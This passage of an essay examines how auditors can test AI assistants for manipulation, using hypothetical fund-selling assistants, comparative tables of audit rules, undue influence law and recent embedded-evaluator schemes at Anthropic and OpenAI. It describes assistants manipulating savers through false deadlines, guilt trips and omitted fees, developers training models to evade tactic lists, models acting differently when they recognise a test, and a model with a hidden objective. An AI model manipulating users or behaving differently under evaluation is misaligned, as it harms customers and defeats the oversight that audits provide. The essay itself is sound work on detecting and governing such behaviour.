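The case for measuring effects is that no list of tactics covers every way of misleading someone. An experiment can detect the influence of an omission, which gives a reviewer no statement to flag. But it also detects the influence of good advice, and it misses lies that have no effect.

An auditor who uses both tests can correct some of the errors of each, but this takes more work. "Both" could mean failing any assistant that does badly on either test, or failing only assistants that do badly on both, and these rules give very different results.

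### Four assistants and five rules

Suppose four companies each offer savers an assistant that recommends the same fund. Auditors test each assistant in a randomised experiment. In the control groups, where people talk to an assistant about holidays, 20 percent buy the fund.

- **Assistant A** uses manipulative tactics in 12 percent of its conversations, but only 20 percent of people buy.
- **Assistant B** uses listed tactics in 1 percent of its conversations. Everything it tells people about the fund is true, but it leaves out the fees and a cheaper alternative, and 30 percent buy.
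- **Assistant C** also uses listed tactics in 1 percent of its conversations. It describes the fund, the fees and the alternative accurately, and 30 percent buy.
- **Assistant D** uses manipulative tactics in 12 percent of its conversations, and 30 percent buy.

An assistant fails the tactics test if more than 5 percent of its conversations contain a listed tactic. It fails the effects test if it raises purchases by more than 5 percentage points. A reviewer who knew all the facts would probably pass only C, although one who cared only about harm to customers might also pass A.

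The fifth rule, adapted for this comparison from the gift cases in undue influence law, has two stages. A high rate of tactics or a large unexplained effect first raises suspicion, and the developer must then explain it or fail the audit. The rule does not come from an existing auditing standard.

The table gives the verdicts, with an asterisk on those that the fully informed reviewer would reject.

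| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactics only** | Fail | Pass* | Pass | Fail |
| **Effects only** | Pass* | Fail | Fail* | Fail |
| **Fail on either** | Fail | Fail | Fail* | Fail |
| **Fail only on both** | Pass* | Pass* | Pass | Fail |
| **Two-stage** | Must explain, fails | Must explain, fails | Must explain, passes | Must explain, fails |

An audit that counts only tactics passes B, although B sells as many funds as D. An audit that measures only effects lets A keep lying and fails C for being convincing, so C's developer could pass by making its explanations worse. Failing any assistant that does badly on either test gives C's developer the same incentive. If an assistant fails only when it does badly on both tests, D's developer can pass by replacing the false deadlines with omissions like B's.

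The two-stage rule classifies all four correctly, but the example makes that easy. B and C have identical first-stage results, so the rule works only if someone can tell them apart in the second stage.

Some invented error rates show how much depends on this. Suppose the tactics test passes 30 of every 100 manipulative assistants and fails 10 of every 100 honest ones. The effects test passes 40 manipulative assistants and fails 20 honest ones. If the two tests make their errors independently, the first four rules would give these results:

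| Rule | Manipulative assistants that pass, per 100 | Honest assistants that fail, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactics only** | 30 | 10 |
| **Effects only** | 40 | 20 |
| **Fail on either** | 12 | 28 |
| **Fail only on both** | 58 | 2 |

Under the two-stage rule, the developers of 88 manipulative assistants and 28 honest ones would have to explain themselves. If a fifth of the manipulative assistants passed on a bad explanation and a tenth of the honest ones failed for lack of a good one, about 30 manipulative assistants would pass and 3 honest ones would fail. The auditor would catch no more manipulation than by counting tactics alone, at much greater expense, but would fail fewer honest assistants. If only one in twenty manipulative assistants passed on a bad explanation, about 16 would pass in total.

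In practice, the two tests' errors would not be fully independent. For example, a review of single conversations and a ten-minute experiment could both miss a user's reliance on an AI system that builds up over several months.

### What would count as a good explanation?

A developer could start by disclosing who pays it and what it trained or instructed the assistant to do. An innocent explanation becomes more plausible for C if its developer earns nothing when people buy the fund, and less plausible for B if its developer earns a commission on each sale. Telling customers about the commission would make them more wary, but they still would not know about the fees.

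A developer may not know what its model has learned to pursue, so the auditor should not rely only on the developer's account. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which one team of auditors had access to a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. That team found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

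Checking conversations against a list of essential facts would help separate B from C. If C's conversations cover nine of ten facts on average and B's cover four, only C's developer has a good explanation, even though neither assistant makes false statements.

The developer could also repeat the experiment with the suspect feature removed. Suppose it instructs B to mention the fees and the cheaper fund in every conversation, and purchases fall from 30 to 21 percent. The omissions would then account for 9 of the 10 percentage points. The same instruction should make little difference to C, which already mentions both.

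The auditor should choose which features to remove, because the developer has an incentive to choose harmless ones. Removing features one at a time can also hide their effect. Suppose D's false deadlines and guilt trips are each enough to persuade the same people. Purchases would stay at 30 percent if the developer removed only one of them, but might fall back to 20 percent if it removed both.

A's developer would probably argue that A's tactics make no difference. That should not excuse a false deadline, just as Mrs Williams could have her mortgage set aside even if she would have signed it anyway. The defence is more reasonable for tactics that have honest uses. If most of A's flags were for appeals to fear, for instance, the developer could show that the warnings were true and proportionate to the risk.

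Showing that a tactic has no effect also takes a large study. If a study has 500 people in each group and 20 percent of both groups buy, the *95 percent confidence interval* (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. With 5,000 people in each group, it runs from about −1.6 to +1.6 points.

One good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer in the second stage is that it encourages larger studies. If the auditor has to prove a large effect, the developer benefits from a small study, because small studies often find nothing significant. A developer that has to prove the effect is small has a reason to pay for a large study.

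Whoever labels the tactics should not know what the customer did afterwards. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an economics paper about AI-labelled job postings, hides pay figures from the person checking which jobs are remote, who might otherwise tend to call well-paid jobs remote. Someone who knows that Ruth moved $40,000 might similarly read pressure into an ordinary sentence. The paper also warns that checking only flagged records misses an important source of error. If an LLM judge overlooks half of D's guilt trips, those conversations end up in the comparison group and can make guilt look less effective than it is.

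### Training against the list

Once auditors publish a list of tactics, developers can train their models to avoid those tactics. If D's developer penalises every listed tactic but continues to reward sales, training may favour whatever else sells the fund, such as flattery or leaving out the fees. The tactic rate could fall from 12 percent to 1 percent while purchases stayed at 30 percent, and an audit that counted only tactics would show a large improvement.

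Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss the related criticism that people may think they have met a requirement because they have ticked every box on an ethics checklist. Their own checklist is deliberately incomplete, and they encourage people to debate it and add questions. An auditor could similarly read the conversations in which people changed their minds most and add any new tactics to next year's list.

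The auditor could also publish the definitions but keep the test conversations and the LLM judge's instructions secret. Lawmakers can keep less secret, because companies need to know what is illegal.

Training against a list of tactics still does some good, because removing false deadlines means customers hear fewer lies, even if another tactic replaces the deadlines. A developer can also game an effects test, for example by making the assistant cautious in first conversations, which experiments usually measure, and pushier after a few weeks. Models that recognise a test may behave differently in use, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of testing a finished model shortly before release.

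### Where the comparison with gifts fails

A judge in an undue influence case usually decides whether one person's gift or contract should stand. An auditor has to judge thousands of conversations together, and an average across them can hide harm to the people who most need protection.

Suppose 1,000 people talk to A, and 100 of them are lonely. Without A's tactics, 20 of the lonely people and 180 of the others would buy the fund. The guilt trips persuade another 20 lonely people to buy, but annoy the others, and 20 fewer of them buy. Total purchases stay at 200, so A passes the effects test even though it has doubled purchases among lonely people. If one of them sued, a judge would not set her loss against the money that other customers kept. Auditors should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine separately, and recruit enough people from each.

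Auditors also influence what they find by choosing the test conversations. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that when one AI model audits another, the results can be sensitive to the context the auditing model receives, such as whether it has a real codebase to work with. A's rate of 12 percent therefore depends partly on the test. An auditor should repeat the test under different conditions before using a difference as small as 4 versus 6 percent to separate a pass from a fail.

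The two-stage rule is also easier to trigger than the legal presumption. English courts require both a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation, while the two-stage rule requires only a high tactic rate or a large effect. The lower threshold seems reasonable for a product with a million customers, because the developer can prepare one explanation that covers them all. Applying it to gifts would force many relatives and friends to defend ordinary generosity in court.

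Justice Dixon thought it fair to put the burden on Mrs Johnson partly because she knew how John Buttress's gift had come about. That reason is weaker for a developer, which may not know why customers find its assistant persuasive. C's developer could be honest and still not know which sentence convinced people. Auditors should therefore accept evidence that the advice was accurate and complete, without demanding a full account of why it persuaded people.

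### Which test suits which decision?

Before release, a product has no customers to study. Auditors could count tactics in simulated conversations for every assistant, and add an experiment with volunteers for products that give financial or health advice or act as companions. Wrongly failing a product at this stage usually just delays its release, so auditors can investigate weak signs of trouble. The auditors required by California's new child safety law could ask for such results when they check whether a company has met its duties.

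After release, tactic counts work well as an alarm. If an update raises false deadlines from 1 to 4 per 1,000 conversations, someone should read the conversations that contain them. To measure effects at the same time, the company could give the update to a randomly chosen 10 percent of customers first and compare their purchases with everyone else's.

Regulators should be able to stop a false deadline without measuring its effect, and European consumer law already lets them by banning the tactic outright. For flattery and omissions, they should also have to show a likely effect. Every conversation leaves something out, so a regulator who could punish any omission would have too much discretion.

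Compensation depends most on effects, because the aim is to repay people for what they lost. For D, the estimated effect suggests that 10 of every 30 purchases happened because of the assistant, assuming it put nobody off buying. No single buyer could win in court on that evidence alone, just as Ruth could not with her group figures. If each buyer pays $800 a year more in fees than a cheaper fund would charge, the assistant has caused $8,000 a year in extra fees among those 30 people.

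A settlement could pay each buyer a third of their loss, or about $267 per year. This would overpay the 20 who would have bought the fund anyway and underpay the other 10, but the company would pay the right total. Each buyer's transcript could help adjust their payment. A customer who asked whether the Friday deadline was real and bought ten minutes after the assistant confirmed it has a stronger claim than one who had already placed an order.

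### Who can connect conversations to what people did?

To measure effects on real customers, someone has to match their conversations with their later decisions. In Ruth's case, the company that runs the assistant has the transcript, while her bank and the fund have records of the $40,000. The company that trained the underlying model may have neither.

AI developers have recently begun to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions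 in predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

In a Ukrainian article about the agreement, Dmytro Syzov (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. An auditor could probably still publish that 30 percent of customers bought a fund, but might have to leave out the conversations that explain why.

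These terms are better for outsiders than some earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

Even with much more access, evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If this happened in a manipulation audit, readers would learn whether the product passed but could not check the developer's explanation.

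On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to a manipulation audit. It will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

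Transluce's staff can use several models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI had to approve each staff member, and they take no payment from the company. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee will receive the full findings.

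This access should help Transluce judge whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulative tactics. But the listed material does not include customers' conversations or records of what customers later did, so Transluce could not use it to measure effects on customers.

Critics have focused on other restrictions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

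Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". That focus limits the study of manipulation more than the missing messages do, because most of the people a chatbot might manipulate are customers.

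An earlier Anthropic pilot came closer to studying customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups designed studies of real conversations. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results, which they analysed independently. A similar scheme could measure effects if a trusted third party matched coded customer records from the assistant's operator and the fund, then gave the auditor only totals. This would require customers' consent or a law permitting it.

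The auditor would still have to trust the company's data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect when a developer secretly replaced a model's answer to one query with its answer to another. On 1,500 small classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting this. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power mattered more than such access. These models were far simpler than a chatbot, but the results suggest that Goyal and colleagues are right to match an auditor's access to the task.

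On that view, a manipulation audit does not always need someone inside the developer. Independent auditors can count tactics and run experiments on volunteers through the ordinary product. This has the advantage of testing the assistant together with the instructions, memory and other software that its operator has added. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said of AI agents that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

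Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Auditors would also need access to sellers' records to measure effects on customers like Ruth.
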